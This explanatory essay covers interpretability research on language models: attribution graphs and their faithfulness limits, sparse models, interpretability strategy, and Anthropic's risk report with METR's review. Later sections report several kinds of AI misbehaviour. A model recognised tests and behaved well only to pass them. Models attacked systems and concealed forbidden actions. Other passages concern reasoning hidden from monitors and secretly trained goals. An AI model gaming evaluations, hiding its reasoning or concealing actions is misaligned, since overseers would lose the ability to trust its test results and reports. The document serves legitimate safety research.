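On unusual prompts, the error terms can leave almost all of the model's computation unexplained. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder does badly on prompts like this one because they are unlike its training data, but a safety researcher would particularly want to understand them.

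Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph led back to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

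The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently answered a question, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The team found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but the comparison required some idea of what to look for.

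### Testing the arrows

Agreement on the output is automatic, so the test is whether changing a feature has the effect the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model, usually by reversing the sign of the activations of a whole group of features, and measured the effect on later features and the output. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as predicted.

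They also tested many pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This makes the graphs a useful source of hypotheses, though any single arrow could still be wrong.

A stricter test compared the effects of the same change in the whole surrogate and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over further layers, and the effects could end up very different in size. The surrogate is therefore a fair guide to a change's immediate effects but a poor guide to its effects many layers later.

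The case studies also make the method look somewhat better than a blind test would. The researchers usually tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, which excluded any effect a change would have had through attention.

Anthropic released software for drawing the graphs for public models. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since discussed replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind.

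### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "36+59=" and found several paths that work in parallel. Some estimate the size of the answer, with varying precision, and lead to features for sums of around 92. Another path handles only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The last layers combine these results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

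The features for pairs of digits act like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having them. Before the threshold, a feature that receives information separately about two numbers a and b computes a sum of the form u(a) + v(b). For any such sum F:

F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active whenever the sum is 5. Then both terms on the left are above zero, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So a network of this kind can't recognize a sum in one step, and needs something like the table entries as an intermediate step.

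The arithmetic features were unusually easy to check. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, which exposed mistakes in their own labels. For example, based on ordinary text, they had mislabeled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Labels are less certain for a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request, because nobody can run every possible input for it.

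Interventions supported the separation between the paths. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as it would if it kept the estimate and added 9 to itself for the last digit. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning (6 + 6 = 12) predicts 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not its new value.

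*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, reports that when Haiku was asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no carrying step in Haiku, although the small recurrent network that Michaud and colleagues converted into a program did store a carry. Haiku probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately, by predicting the answers.

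The two accounts predict different mistakes. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make this mistake on 31 + 42, which has nothing to carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could be ten too high or ten too low on either sum whenever its estimate is off by more than five. Counting a model's errors on sums without a carry would therefore be a simple way to check the graph without a transcoder.

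### The right output by different steps

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how this can happen, but asks readers to treat the results as very preliminary.

The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

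|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same steps. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The original layer processes this input like any other, with three active neurons. But training penalizes the transcoder for active features, so the transcoder learned a single feature that detects the whole repeated input and produces the whole answer. This shortcut had already appeared when the repeated input made up 5% of the data.

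To see why this matters, suppose for simplicity that the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and sends the result to the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active near the repeated input.

| First three inputs | Original layer | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The surrogate matches the original perfectly on the repeated input, but each of its outputs depends on all three inputs, so lowering one input lowers all three outputs. The penalty for complexity has led to a false account of the calculation, much as it did when the LIME-style surrogate attributed a risk score to police patrols.

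Olah thinks researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, and its description may be awkward without being misleading, but a transcoder describes a calculation and can get it wrong. Requiring the transcoder to match the original model after every layer gives some protection. Similarly, a sorting program that has to match another program's memory after every step probably uses the same method.

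Features that can write to many layers weaken this protection, because they can skip steps. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but the graph is unfaithful if the original model builds up the signal step by step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true steps were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same behaviour.

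Some steps in a graph are still credible. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the companion paper found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and the researchers could manipulate that step. Such a shortcut would be more likely to leave Texas out of the graph than to add it falsely. The absence of an intermediate step from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. This also applies to the carry missing from the graph for addition.

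Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and its Jacobian, the table of how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the absolute-value layer, changing one input affects only the output in the same position, but with the shortcut it affects all three. Penalizing this difference removed the shortcut in the toy problem, although some of the other features were still slightly inaccurate. In a real model, a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that represent several concepts at once produce small, irrelevant responses.

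### Simplicity built in during training

Another approach is to train the language model itself so that its steps are easier to read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. If a neuron could receive input from 1,000 others but only ten of those weights are nonzero, a person has ten connections to examine.

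The researchers compared sparse models with ordinary, dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. When they instead deleted only the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task fell severely. This test rules out another circuit in the model that could do the same job.

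A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models, where one weight may contribute differently to many circuits.

For a model of a given size, making more of the weights zero gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues found that larger models improve this trade-off. But they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than that.

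They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which convert the activations at each layer of one model into activations for the other. The training requires good predictions from any mixture of layers, such as three from the dense model followed by five from the sparse one. This is much more demanding than matching the final output. But the sparse model is again a surrogate, so a researcher who reads its circuits still has to check that the dense model uses the same ones.

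### Full understanding and useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for an ambitious goal. Developers currently learn that a model can be tricked into revealing dangerous information only when somebody finds a prompt that does it. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model might let people block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Better understanding could also let companies use models in finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

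Blocking every trick would require something like a proof. Small unexplained errors weakened the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues even for one-layer networks, and a surrogate with a 21.7% reconstruction error is far too imprecise to support such a proof.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao accepts that less ambitious methods may be useful sooner, but argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening. Gao also points to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful.

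However, the Google DeepMind team of Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock method for modular addition, gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose a task where success would show real progress, try the simplest methods first, and move to complicated ones only when those fail. It argues that ambitious work should also be judged by its results on tasks, not by its reconstruction error.

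Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic countered this with a steering vector, which comes from comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts:

v = activations on a prompt that looks like a test − activations on one that doesn't

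They then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations during the tests, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did not beat it.

The 8% should be interpreted with care because changing a model's activations may cause bad behaviour as well as uncover it, and Nanda and colleagues say that telling the two apart is a central difficulty. Still, the audit used the model's internals to show that a perfect test score was misleading, which is more than most explanations in this field have done.

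Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simple methods on other tasks. Nanda's team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from models. Their successes came when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. The autoencoders helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person, and helped researchers identify a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* similarly found that Haiku represents possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of a poem.

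These results support the pragmatic view for questions that people can already state and test. A team that wants to detect a known kind of behaviour should collect examples and train a simple probe before building a transcoder. The results are less decisive about Gao's goal, because a task can measure success only on problems whose answers somebody knows. Nanda and colleagues recognize this danger. They imagine a lie detector that catches only open statements of an intention to lie, so it scores perfectly on a benchmark of such statements but misses a strategic liar. Testing for an aim that a model has successfully hidden is harder still, and an account of the whole mechanism would be most valuable there, if anyone could produce one.

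### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's own team has now made a similar shift. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was prioritizing work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years it had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Doing this completely has proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into text is proving more manageable.

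Reading a model's written reasoning has become a less dependable way to supervise it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

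One of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic describes as training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. Like any autoencoder, it is meant to rebuild its input, in this case activations, from the text. Accurate rebuilding would show that the text contains information about the activations, but the network that rebuilds them could still use the words differently from how a human reader understands them, so the text needs testing against other evidence.

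Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It measures the effects of small changes in the activations and averages them over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise. Their improved version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate average for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this weighting discards the bad ones. In their evaluations, the improved version revealed the intermediate values that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did.

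Checking a readout against intermediate values is a better test than asking whether the text sounds plausible, but it requires knowing the right values. Someone who tested such a tool on 36 + 59 might mark it wrong for not reporting a carried 1, a step that appears in Haiku's own explanation but may not be part of its computation. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the answer into the model themselves. Anthropic has introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. If the researchers chose those behaviours, they can compare the reports with what they taught the model.

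Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### The case that current models are safe

Anthropic also has to decide how much all this evidence justifies. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (having aims that conflict with what people intend) was low. The report claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It listed as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

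In October, METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

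The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning implies that people are justified in relying on a model whose aims nobody has verified, as long as it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That justification weakens as models become more capable. Mythos 5.2, which can do more of its reasoning out of sight, came out the month after the review.
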